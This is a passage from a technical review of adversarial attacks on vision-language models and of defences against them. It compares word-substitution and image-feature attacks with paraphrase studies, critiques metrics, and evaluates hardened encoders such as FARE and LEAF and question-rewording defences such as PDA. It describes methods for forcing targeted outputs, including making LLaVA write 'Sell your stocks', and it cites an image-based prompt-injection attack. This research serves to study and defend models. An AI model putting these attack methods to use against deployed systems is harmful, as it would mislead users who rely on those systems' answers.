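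Across the models, people judged the altered inputs understandable enough to do the task in 60–76% of assessments. They also located the objects more accurately than the models did. At least some of the failures were therefore due to the models rather than unusable inputs. The other 24–40% of assessments suggest that many altered inputs were too damaged for a person to use. Because MoST can change the image as well as the prompt, these figures don't show what share of prompts kept their meaning.

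Weissl and colleagues also score only where the model places its boxes, not what it names the objects. If a prompt asks for a "pachyderm" instead of an "elephant", the model may legitimately use a different name in its answer, and counting that as an error would repeat the problem in the film-review example.

### Similarity thresholds, antonym filters and one-word budgets

Attack designers have tried to limit changes in meaning, most often by requiring a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences. The minimum is 0.5 for JMTFA and 0.95 for VLAttack. In Chiang and Lee's experiments, replacing words with antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms, so no threshold could separate the two. BAE, another BERT-based attack, requires a similarity of 0.936, yet only 3% of its substitutions scored above 5 in the ratings that Hauser and colleagues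 collected.

A high threshold still limits the attacker. With VLAttack's threshold and one replaced word, text-only success rates mostly fall between 10% and 33%. Changed meaning is less likely to explain these rates than those for JMTFA's three-word attacks, but nobody has checked how many of the altered questions kept their meaning.

Comparing the old and new word directly catches antonyms better. This often involves counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well such vectors separate true synonyms from other substitutions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for words that match a different sense of the old word.

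An antonym filter alone does little to preserve meaning, because antonyms are rare among BERT's candidates and the filter allows swaps such as "car" for "door". JMTFA's filter may exclude more than antonyms, since Guan and colleagues describe it as a matrix of similar words, but they give no threshold for it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, accept part of the criticism. They note that a language model filling the gap in "I [MASK] you" may propose either "love" or "hate", and they use counter-fitted vectors to avoid this. However, their minimum similarity is 0.4, lower than TextFooler's 0.5, and they fall back on BERT-Attack when a word has no vector. From the permitted words, they choose the one that makes the caption least similar to its picture. This favours captions that no longer describe the picture, and the study included no human ratings to show how often that happened.

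A one-word budget prevents bad substitutions from accumulating. By the formula above, going from three words to one greatly raises the chance of keeping the meaning. But if the word names the object being asked about, even one replacement can change the correct answer.

### What "without paraphrasing" can mean for JMTFA

Morris and colleagues treat synonym substitution as an easier way to produce some kinds of paraphrase. JMTFA is also meant to keep the text's meaning, but the volunteers' scores don't show that it usually succeeds.

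"Without paraphrasing" therefore describes JMTFA only in the narrow sense that the attack doesn't rewrite whole questions. The attack still changes their wording, and its success rates don't show what happens when the meaning stays the same. Some of the altered questions may be paraphrases, but Guan and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for them.

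## Paraphrase studies and how they compare with the attacks

Paraphrase studies reword text without changing its meaning and measure how much the model's output changes. Most do not choose rewordings for the damage they do, so the results are averages over ordinary rewordings. An attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of inputs for which a search found a change that worked.

### The Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric

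Schlegel and colleagues, whose summary of JMTFA contains the 50% and 80% figures, designed the Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric (PRSM) for image search. CLIP ranks a collection of images for a query and again for each paraphrase of it, and PRSM measures how similar the rankings are. Let q₁ to qₘ be the versions of a query, R(q) the ranked list of images for q, and R_k(q) the first k images in that list. The metric has a global and a local form:

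PRSM_global = [2 ÷ m(m − 1)] · Σ ρ(R(qᵢ), R(qⱼ))

PRSM_local(k) = [2 ÷ m(m − 1)] · Σ |R_k(qᵢ) ∩ R_k(qⱼ)| ÷ k

Both formulas average over all pairs of versions. In the global form, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The local form uses the share of the top k images that two versions have in common. Neither formula involves the correct image, so a model that always returned the same wrong images would get a perfect score.

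The queries were 170,832 captions from the Social Counterfactuals dataset, such as "A photo of a young female academic". (Schlegel and colleagues call them "query-result pairs".) They reworded the captions in three ways:

- **Free paraphrase:** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote each caption twice, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 captions by hand.
- **Prefix:** the caption began with "an image of", "a photo of", "a picture of" or none of these.
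- **Attributes:** GPT-5 supplied synonyms for the two demographic attributes, here "young" and "female", and the researchers replaced one or both.

| Versions compared | Top-100 overlap | Top-1,000 overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and free paraphrase | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.030 |
| "An image of" and "a picture of" | 0.891 | 0.925 | 0.024 |
| "An image of" and no prefix | 0.785 | 0.852 | 0.023 |
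| Original and new first attribute | 0.699 | 0.772 | 0.021 |
| Original and new second attribute | 0.739 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Original and both attributes new | 0.631 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

A free paraphrase replaces about 36 of the first 100 images. Swapping both attributes for synonyms has much the same effect, although Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that some synonyms may not mean exactly what the original words do. They also conclude that CLIP is robust to dropping the prefix, but doing so replaces 21 or 22 images, not far below the 26 replaced when only the second attribute changes.

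Top-100 overlap differs little between captions about men and captions about women. With free paraphrases, it is 0.688 for men and 0.669 for women, but when the attributes change, it is higher for women. Oddly, both free-paraphrase figures are above the overall 0.642. To explain this, the 25,080 captions outside the two groups would need an overlap as low as about 0.43. Another possibility is that each group had its own, smaller collection of images, which would leave fewer candidates for the top 100.

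### A correlation of 0.024 beside an overlap of 0.925

When "a picture of" replaces "an image of", 92.5% of the top 1,000 images stay the same, but the rank correlation is close to zero. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that users may see consistent results even though the full rankings are very unstable.

The two numbers are compatible. If the collection has one image per caption, the top 1,000 are only 0.6% of it. If 925 of them stayed in the top 1,000 and the order were otherwise random, the correlation would be about 0.016.

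CLIP seems unlikely to behave like this, though, because it scores every image by its cosine similarity to the same text vector. A change to this vector that barely affects the top 1,000 should barely affect the rest. If the old and new scores followed a joint normal distribution, an overlap of 92.5% would imply a correlation above 0.99.

One possible explanation is that the calculation compared image identifiers instead of ranks. Suppose a query ranks six images in the order 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, and its paraphrase ranks them 6, 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. Every image has moved by one place, and the correlation between the images' ranks is 0.83. But if someone passes the two lists of identifiers to a standard Spearman function, it compares 3 with 6, 6 with 3 and so on, and returns −0.66. In a long list with arbitrary numbering, the result would usually be close to zero.

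The printed formula applies ρ to R(q), "the ranked list of retrieved images", which fits either calculation. The results also raise doubts, because the correlation is slightly higher for free paraphrases than for the change of prefix, even though free paraphrases disturb the top of the ranking far more. This doesn't prove an error, and Schlegel and colleagues link no code that would settle the question. Until someone recalculates the correlations, they are weak evidence that CLIP's full rankings are unstable. The overlap figures don't depend on this calculation.

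### Paraphrased image searches

Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. GPT-3 wrote five candidates for each of 5,000 COCO captions, and native English speakers rated how closely the paraphrases matched the originals on a scale from 0 to 5. Only pairs with a perfect score stayed in the test, which left 4,155 captions with one paraphrase each.

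They chose not to use Spearman's correlation because it compares complete lists and gives no extra weight to the first results. One of their measures is average overlap, which for the top k results is

AO@k = (1 ÷ k) · Σ |first d results in common| ÷ d, for d from 1 to k.

If one query returns A, B, C and the other returns A, C, D, they share 1 of 1, 1 of 2 and 2 of 3 results at the three depths, so AO@3 is 0.72. The first result matters most because it counts at every depth.

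For CLIP, the top ten images for a query and its paraphrase overlap by 67.0% on average when the collection has 5,000 images and by 52.8% when it has 128,000. The queries are the same in both tests, so the size of the collection affects the result considerably. In one example, changing "kid" to "child" replaces all but one of the top images.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how text changes affect retrieval accuracy. They measured summed recall, which is the total of recall at ranks 1, 5 and 10 in both directions of retrieval, with a maximum of 600. CLIP scores 361.8 on clean captions. The table shows how much each change lowers this score.

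| Level | Change and relative loss for CLIP |
|---|---|
| Characters | Keyboard typos 35.1%, replacement 34.6%, swaps 31.7%, deletion 31.0%, insertion 30.0%, text-recognition errors 18.6% |
| Words | Synonyms 13.4%, swaps 11.8%, insertion 8.8%, deletion 8.1%, added punctuation 4.9% |
| Sentences | Passive voice 3.6%, back-translation 3.0%, casual style 1.3%, formal style 1.1%, active voice 0.6% |

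Back-translation means translating a caption into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. It lowers CLIP's performance by 3.0%, while damaged spelling lowers it by ten times as much in most cases. Synonym replacement reduces it by 13.4%, perhaps partly because some of the synonyms don't fit the sentence.

A 3.0% loss in recall is compatible with large changes in the top ten results because recall depends only on where the correct image ranks. A query about a man on skis may have dozens of suitable photographs, and these can change places without affecting recall. Gains and losses also offset each other, so if a paraphrase loses the correct image for 8% of queries and finds it for another 5%, recall falls by only three points.

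Cheng and colleagues built a model to handle paraphrases better, and it shows the same difference between consistency and accuracy. The model adds layers to a language model with fixed weights to align its output with images. In the larger collection, its average overlap is 60.2%, compared with CLIP's 52.8%. Yet back-translation reduces its summed recall by 3.5%, slightly more than it reduces CLIP's.

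### Reworded questions about images

In visual question answering, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes after rewording. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes questions that the model answered wrongly before the rewording.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses paraphrases as an attack. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the method starts with an input the model answers correctly and generates paraphrases until the answer changes or the wording drifts too far from the original. It then turns the successful changes into general rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which". It discards rules that alter the meaning and picks a varied set that causes many errors. A person then decides which of these rules expose real bugs.

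The rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. This figure is a ratio, not a flip rate, and it covers reading comprehension and sentiment analysis as well as questions about images. The search and the rules also measure different things, because the search looks for the most harmful paraphrase of one question, while a rule makes the same change wherever it applies.

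Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, instead had human annotators write three rephrasings for each of 40,504 VQAv2 questions. A second round of checks rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rephrasings, and annotators rewrote the rejected ones. Accuracy for MUTAN, one of the models tested, fell from 59.08% on the original questions to 46.87% on the rephrasings.

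Shah and colleagues also report a consensus score, CS(k), which is the share of all possible sets of k versions of a question in which the model gets every version right. With k = 4, the model has to answer the original and all three rephrasings correctly. MUTAN did this for 32.76% of the questions, and Pythia, which won the 2018 VQA Challenge, for 39.49%.

These scores give a minimum success rate for an attacker who can choose among the three rephrasings. The consensus score counts an answer as right if it earns any credit at all, so by this standard MUTAN got at least 59.08% of the original questions right. Since it got all four versions right for only 32.76%, at least one rephrasing must have fooled it on

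1 − 32.76 ÷ 59.08 = 44.5%

or more of the questions it had answered correctly.

However, MUTAN's published scores are inconsistent. By the definition of CS, a CS(3) of 38.94 and a CS(4) of 32.76 require a CS(2) of at least 45.1, but the published CS(2) is 43.63. If the mistake is in CS(4), the true CS(4) still can't exceed CS(3), so the minimum success rate would be 34%. Unless several of the figures are wrong, three rephrasings that people wrote without trying to fool the model therefore turn at least a third of its correct answers into incorrect ones.

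### Flip rates for recent models

Two newer studies use language models to write the paraphrases. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, generated ten paraphrases of each question in NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. At least one of the ten changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 33% of the questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested questions about chest X-rays from three hospital datasets. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged to have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases of 26,850 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% of a sample of 500 pairs.

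| Model | Questions | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench, any of ten rephrasings | 33 |
| MedGemma-4B | Chest X-rays | 6.7–13.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | Chest X-rays | 10.6–17.8 |
| RadFM | Chest X-rays | 27.0–36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Chest X-rays, 500 hardest questions | 8.7–19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chest X-rays, 500 hardest questions | 22.8 |

Each range covers the datasets on which that model was tested. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the hardest test, because Sadanandan and Behzadan selected the 500 questions on which models changed their answers most often. They conclude that "even the most capable general-purpose VLMs" change their answers, but both models tested are small and inexpensive, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

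It is also unclear whether the X-ray rates are per question or per paraphrase. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip as a change under any of a question's paraphrases, but they label the results "per-paraphrase". If each paraphrase flips 6.7% of answers and questions have 2.7 paraphrases on average, about 17% of questions would flip at least once, assuming flips are independent.

How often the answer changes also depends on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changes 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changes 10–15%. Asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?" changes 25–35%. Feature attacks on text usually replace single words, so they don't cover the rewordings that change these medical models' answers most often.

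A model can have a low flip rate without being accurate or even using the image. On one of the datasets, GPT-5-mini has 5.6% accuracy and an 8.7% flip rate, so most of its answers are consistently wrong. An attack success rate would cover only the few questions it answered correctly. When a blank image replaces the X-ray, MedGemma-27B keeps the same answer for 85% of questions about whether a finding is present.

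### One rewording or the worst of many

Suppose one paraphrase changes 5% of a model's answers. An attacker who can try 20 paraphrases needs only one to work. If their effects are independent, at least one changes the answer for

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

of the questions. The same model could therefore have a flip rate of 5% or 64%, depending on whether the researcher reports the average or the worst case.

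Real paraphrases aren't independent. If each of the 20 changes the answers to 5% of questions, the worst-case rate can be anywhere from 5%, when they all affect the same questions, to 100%, when each affects different ones.

Rosenfeld and colleagues provide data on where real models fall between these extremes, but for changes to images. They made 27 altered versions of each image, using small shifts, rotations, changes of scale and added text.

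| Model | Average share of answers changed, % | Changed at least once, % | Expected if independent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 36 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 52 | 92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 23 | 67 |
| InternVL | 6 | 32 | 81 |

The worst-case rates are five to six times the averages, but well below what they would be if each alteration changed answers independently of the others. The answers to some questions change under many alterations, while others never change. If paraphrases behave similarly, 20 of them with an average flip rate of 5% would together change many more than 5% of answers, but far fewer than the 64% expected under independence.

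Some of the 27 versions are also less harmless than others. For 93% of images, at least one version changes GPT-4o's answer, but this is almost entirely due to the added text, which includes instructions such as 'Answer "No"'. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes the answer at least once for 19% of images.

The worst-case rate depends on when the search stops. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tries random image changes to find some that change the answer and some that don't, and stops after 15 attempts if none has changed it. If each attempt on an image had a 5% chance of changing the answer, this search would miss such a change 46% of the time.

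A feature attack searches more efficiently than trying changes at random, because PGD follows gradients. If a study reports only the average result across paraphrases, or even the worst of ten, the paraphrases have a much smaller chance to succeed than the attack does.

### Comparisons on the same model and questions

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) made the closest comparison between paraphrase and a gradient-based attack in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*. They tested BUTD, a model that answers questions using features of detected image regions, on the VQAv2 validation set. They paraphrased each question by translating it into French and Portuguese and back, then used the candidate that seemed closest in meaning to the original. Human evaluators judged 84% of a sample of 100 to be similar.

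| Input to BUTD | Accuracy, % | Relative drop, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.32 | – |
| Paraphrased question | 54.03 | 14.7 |
| Altered image features, two steps | 30.83 | 51.3 |
| Both | 22.09 | 65.1 |
| Altered image features, six steps and a larger budget | 18.05 | 71.5 |

The paraphrases changed 36.72% of the answers but lowered accuracy by only 9.3 points. Some of these changes turned wrong answers into right ones or into other wrong ones. If every answer is simply right or wrong, these two figures put the paraphrase's attack success rate between 15% and 36%. The two-step image attack succeeds at least 51% of the time by the same reasoning. (VQAv2 gives partial credit, so these limits are approximate.)

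The image attack is therefore clearly more effective than one paraphrase on this model. But it had the advantage of using the model's gradients, while Tang and colleagues chose each paraphrase for its similarity to the original without checking its effect on the model. They also altered the region features directly, which an attacker who can only supply an image can't do. The attack changes features, but its objective is to make the answer wrong, so it isn't a feature attack in the same sense as Co-Attack or JMTFA.

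Changing both inputs lowers accuracy by 65.1%, compared with the 58.5% expected if the two effects were independent. The image change and the paraphrase may reinforce each other, but 58.5% is only a rough baseline because these figures are drops in accuracy, not success rates.

Results from Rosenfeld and colleagues allow a comparison of attack and paraphrase in which neither uses gradients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its answers to 67% of the questions stay the same across ten rephrasings, and 85% of those stable answers are right, so it gives a right and stable answer to 57% of all questions. For the other 21.7%, the model's answer is right but at least one rephrasing changes it. The worst of ten rephrasings therefore has a success rate of about 28% on the questions the model originally answered correctly (21.7/78.7).

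The same calculation gives about 21% for the image changes, and 38% for an attacker who can try either kind of change. Rephrasing therefore succeeds more often than mild image changes on this model, even though it had ten attempts and the image changes probably had more. A language model wrote the rephrasings, so a few may have changed the meaning.

Cheng and colleagues compared different text edits on CLIP, using the same captions and the same measure. Character errors and synonym replacement did much more damage than back-translation or changes of style. This is true on average, but a search might still find a paraphrase that does serious damage.

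Other comparisons are less sound. JMTFA's three-word substitutions succeed on 50.95% of ViLT's correct answers on VQAv2, and the minimum for the worst of three human rephrasings on MUTAN is 34–45%. These figures share a dataset, but the models, scoring and search differ. The 28.34% success rate for replacing one word on CLIP-ViT also should not be compared with the 3.0% loss from back-translation, because the first comes from an attack on Flickr30K and the second is a net change in summed recall on COCO.

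None of these studies runs a feature attack and a search for harmful paraphrases under the same conditions, so they don't show whether feature attacks without paraphrasing are stronger or weaker than attacks that paraphrase.

### An experiment under one protocol

A direct test would use a single model, a fixed set of questions that it answers correctly, and several kinds of attack on each question:

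1. a feature attack on the image alone;
2. word substitutions chosen by their effect on the features;
3. whole-question paraphrases chosen in the same way;
4. the image attack with the substitutions, and again with the paraphrases.

To isolate the effect of paraphrasing, a study needs to give the substitutions and the paraphrases the same objective and the same number of tries. For example, the attacker could evaluate 50 candidate questions of each type and keep the one that moves the features furthest. The image attack needs its own limit because a gradient step takes more computing time than a single evaluation. Researchers could measure the computing time each attack uses and report success at several limits, since one method may do better with a few tries and another with many.

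People would have to check the altered questions while looking at the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) describes a suitable check for word substitutions, in which crowd workers judged meaning, grammar and whether their own answer would stay the same. One of its attacks replaces "large" with "big" in a question about a church, which keeps the meaning, while another changes the meaning by turning "Is her hair pulled back?" into "Is her wig pulled back?" If the same reviewers assess substitutions and paraphrases without knowing which is which, researchers can report each success rate before and after removing questions whose answer changed.

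Scoring should accept every reasonable answer, not just the reference answer. Randomly chosen paraphrases and random image noise would give the average-case rates. For the combined attacks, the researchers should also count the questions on which only the combination succeeds when each attack gets the same total number of tries.

With a thousand questions, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Because every attack uses the same questions, the researchers could compare methods question by question and detect smaller differences than separate samples would allow. Testing both a fused model such as ViLT and a current LVLM would show whether the result holds for models that write their own answers as well as those that choose from fixed ones.

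## Tests against hardened encoders and reworded prompts

A defence experiment changes only one part of a system and repeats the attack. If an image attack fails after a hardened vision encoder replaces the original, its success depended on how far small pixel changes could move the original encoder's features. Rewording the question shows whether the attack depended on the prompt's wording.

### Training the vision encoder to hold its features still

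FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses a feature attack as a training method. For each training image x, PGD looks for an altered image z whose embedding lies as far as possible from the one the original CLIP gives to x. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to pull that embedding back. With e for the encoder in training and e₀ for the original, it minimises

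max ‖e(z) − e₀(x)‖², with z inside the budget around x.

The clean image is inside the perturbation budget, so a low loss also keeps its embedding close to the one the original encoder produces. The hardened encoder can therefore be used in LLaVA without retraining the adapter or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between the image and any text changes by at most twice the distance the embedding moves, divided by the embedding's length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

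Training takes two passes over the ImageNet photographs, without their labels, and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match each altered image with its ImageNet category name, which can distort the features of anything outside those categories. Its training objective also doesn't depend on the length of the embedding, even though LLaVA's adapter uses unnormalized features.

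### What happens when the encoder goes into LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B produce six chosen sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", on 25 images each. They counted a success only if the output contained the exact sentence. A separate, untargeted attack on 500 images per dataset tried to make captions and answers as bad as possible. Both attacks used the whole model's gradients, so they were output attacks, not feature attacks. In the table, the superscript gives the training budget in 255ths, and COCO captions are scored with CIDEr.

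| Vision encoder | Targeted success at 4/255, % | VQAv2 clean, % | VQAv2 at 4/255, % | COCO clean | COCO at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| FARE² | 2.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 0 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 0 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 88.3 | 35.3 |

At 2/255, the targeted attack also succeeded every time on the original encoder and never on a hardened one. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attack ran for 10,000 optimisation steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues found it much less successful with 500 steps, so a shorter test would have made any defence look better.

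Swapping the encoder was enough to stop the targeted attack, even though the language model was unchanged. The language model would presumably still write "Sell your stocks" if it received the right features, but an attacker limited to perturbations of 4/255 can no longer produce them.

The untargeted attack still seriously degrades FARE⁴'s performance, cutting its VQAv2 accuracy from 68.3% (clean) to 30.5% and its caption score by 60%. As with undefended LVLMs, it is much easier to make a description wrong than to produce a specific one. FARE reduces how far the features move but does not stop them from moving.

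Hardening also lowers accuracy on clean images. With FARE⁴, accuracy falls by 6.2 points on VQAv2 and by 9.5 points on TextVQA, from 37.1% to 27.6%. Reading text in a picture depends on fine detail, and hardening may make the encoder less sensitive to some of that detail.

Attacks made on the original encoder don't work on the hardened one. Altered COCO images that reduce ordinary LLaVA's score to 3.1 leave LLaVA with FARE⁴ at 105.3, about the same as its score on clean images. An attacker therefore has to build the attack on the hardened encoder, which is possible here because its weights are public.

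### Sim-CLIP and later tests

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, so training aligns the direction of the clean and altered embeddings and ignores their length. An encoder could satisfy this objective by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, Sim-CLIP holds one of the two embeddings constant while adjusting the other, then swaps their roles.

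In their targeted test at 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 100 attempts against the original CLIP, three against FARE² and one against Sim-CLIP². It never succeeded against the version of either method trained at 4/255. The difference of two attempts between FARE² and Sim-CLIP² is too small to rank the methods.

Hossain and Imteaj also report better caption scores under untargeted attack, with 90.3 for Sim-CLIP⁴ and 83.5 for FARE⁴ on COCO at 4/255. But FARE's designers, Schlarmann and colleagues, measured 40.9 for FARE⁴ in the same LVLM at the same budget, so the attack in the Sim-CLIP paper was probably much weaker. In a separate comparison in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), the two encoders are close. On one question-answering dataset at 4/255, accuracy is 42.5% with FARE⁴, 40.7% with Sim-CLIP⁴ and 52.1% with a larger robust encoder. That attack was also mild, since the original CLIP kept 34.8%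 accuracy, while the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% on both of their question-answering datasets.

Larger perturbation budgets weaken the protection. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that targeted attacks at 16/255 succeed much more often on LLaVA with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴ than on models adversarially trained from the start. FARE's perfect score against targeted attacks therefore holds for budgets up to the one used in training, but an attacker who accepts a more visible change can get past the defense.

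Results depend on the strength of the attack as well as the budget. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA with FARE⁴ scores 108.7 on COCO with clean images and 67.2 at 4/255. In two tests at 8/255, the score falls to 48.6 and 17.9, and the second test also reduces the original CLIP to 0% on question answering. Newer training methods have made modest progress at this budget. One of them, in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), beats FARE by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points on captions and 1.4% on question answering.

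Hardened encoders can also help attackers, since VEAttack did more harm to Qwen-VL with images built on a hardened CLIP.

### Hardening the text encoder

FARE does not defend against altered text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) apply the same objective to CLIP's text encoder, so that the embedding of a misspelt sentence stays close to the original embedding of the correct one. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), is named after the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another.

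LEAF searches for the most harmful edit in two rounds. It first tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. A filter rejects edits that create a new English word, because changing "cat" to "car" alters the meaning, and training the encoder to treat the two as equal would damage the encoder. Without this filter, CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5% after it.

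In the main test, CLIP sorts AG News articles by topic while an attacker changes one character. With a FARE image encoder and the ordinary text encoder, accuracy under attack is 44.5%. LEAF raises it to about 63% and lowers accuracy on clean text by less than one point. Training on random typos instead of the worst of 50 raises accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, so roughly half the benefit doesn't require an attack during training.

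In image search on COCO, the attacker edits the query to resemble an unrelated text. Changing two characters lowers R@1 from 49.1% to 30.7% for ordinary CLIP and from 48.7% to 40.2% for the version with both encoders hardened.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combine the two hardened encoders but attack them one at a time, with altered photographs on ImageNet and altered text on AG News. They say that attacks optimised jointly on image and text, which they didn't study, might still succeed. The separate results don't show whether joint attacks would work, because partial damage from the image and the text can add up, as it seems to have done in the retrieval experiments on ALBEF.

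LEAF also leaves out word substitutions, which nearly all the multimodal attacks on retrieval and question answering use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded them because substitutions often change a sentence's meaning, and they cite an earlier attack that changed the meaning of 56.5% of the sentences it altered. Hardening an encoder against substitutions would partly teach it to ignore real differences in meaning.

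### Asking the question in other ways

Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation (PDA), from Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, leaves the model and the image alone and changes the questions. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes five versions of the user's question, mostly by swapping words and short phrases.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions about single visual facts. "What colour is the door?" might become "Is there a door?", "Is the door red?" and "Is the door green?"
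3. The VLM answers all 15, the language model turns each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a majority vote.

The language model writes the questions without access to the image, so the altered pixels can't influence them. The attacker has optimised the image to spoil the answer to one question, so the vision-language model may still be able to answer others about the same scene.

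Xu and colleagues also test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the image over many sampled paraphrases, sets of sub-questions or both. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2, in per cent.

| Attack on the image | No defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 87 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 45 | 75 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 39 | 72 |
| Adaptive, over paraphrases | 41 | 72 |
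| Adaptive, over sub-questions | 40 | 70 |
| Adaptive, over both | 42 | 74 |

At 2/255, PDA restores about three-quarters of the accuracy that PGD removes, and the strongest adaptive attack lowers the restored accuracy by only five points. The adaptive attack that averages over both kinds of variation models the defence most fully, so it is surprising that it is the weakest of the three. This may be because averaging over more kinds of question takes more samples than the attack used.

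The attacks look weak. Without a defence, LLaVA keeps 42% accuracy on VQAv2 under this PGD attack at 4/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the same model to 0% on the same dataset and budget. Differences in questions and scoring can hardly explain the whole gap. Simple JPEG compression, which discards fine pixel detail, raises accuracy under PGD from 45% to 68%, so many of the adversarial perturbations were fragile. PDA's 70–75% accuracy is good evidence that it works against ordinary PGD, but little evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

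PDA also takes longer, at 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5 in a test with the 13B version of LLaVA. On altered images made with LLaVA, it raises GPT-5's VQAv2 accuracy from 81% to 90% and Claude's from 82% to 88%. The comparison has no clean-image results for these commercial models, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions rather than from resisting the attack.

### Image changes that survive a change of prompt

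An attacker can also prepare for prompts in advance. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tried to make one altered image produce the answer "unknown" whatever the user asks. Their Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) adds a change to the prompt's embedding during optimisation. In Co-Attack, the text and image changes pursue the same wrong answer, but in CroPA they compete. With δᵥ for the image change, δₜ for the prompt change and L for the loss on the target text T, CroPA solves

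min over δᵥ, max over δₜ, of L(f(v + δᵥ, t + δₜ), T).

CroPA optimizes the prompt change to restore a normal answer, so the image change has to work under harder conditions. The attacker then discards the prompt change and uses only the altered image. When Luo and colleagues converted the altered prompt embeddings back into words, they got the original words, so CroPA trains against variations that cannot be typed as text.

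The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, on OpenFlamingo-9B with an image budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded only if the model answered exactly "unknown". CroPA also used ten prompts.

| Test prompts | Image built on one prompt | Built on ten prompts | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that suit any image | 24 | 67 | 92 |
| Questions about the particular image | 39 | 86 | 98 |
| Classification | 21 | 64 | 70 |
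| Captioning | 5 | 31 | 34 |
| Average | 22 | 62 | 74 |

Most of the gain comes from using ten prompts instead of one, and using more than ten helps little. Captioning is much harder to control than question answering, perhaps because "unknown" is a plausible answer to a question but a strange caption. CroPA's average success rate also varies with the target text, from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor". The images' success rate is close to zero on other kinds of model.

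Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced CroPA's main findings and improved the attack by adding feature objectives. They have an image generator draw the target text, then start from a perturbation that moves the original image's encoder features towards those of the drawing. They report that this raises the success rate substantially. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, 2026) describes an attack that uses the image to change how the model interprets the prompt.

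### How much the exact wording matters

CroPA tests its images on prompts that differ in meaning and even in task, so its 22% success rate for images built on one prompt may not mean that these attacks depend heavily on wording. An attack may fail because the new prompt asks for something different. For example, an image optimised to spoil the answer to "What colour is the door?" could fail on "Describe this image" and still work on "Which colour is the door?"

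The defence comparisons by Xu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They tested several ways of asking each question again, all on LLaVA-1.5-7B with VQAv2. The baselines differ slightly because the results come from two sets of runs.

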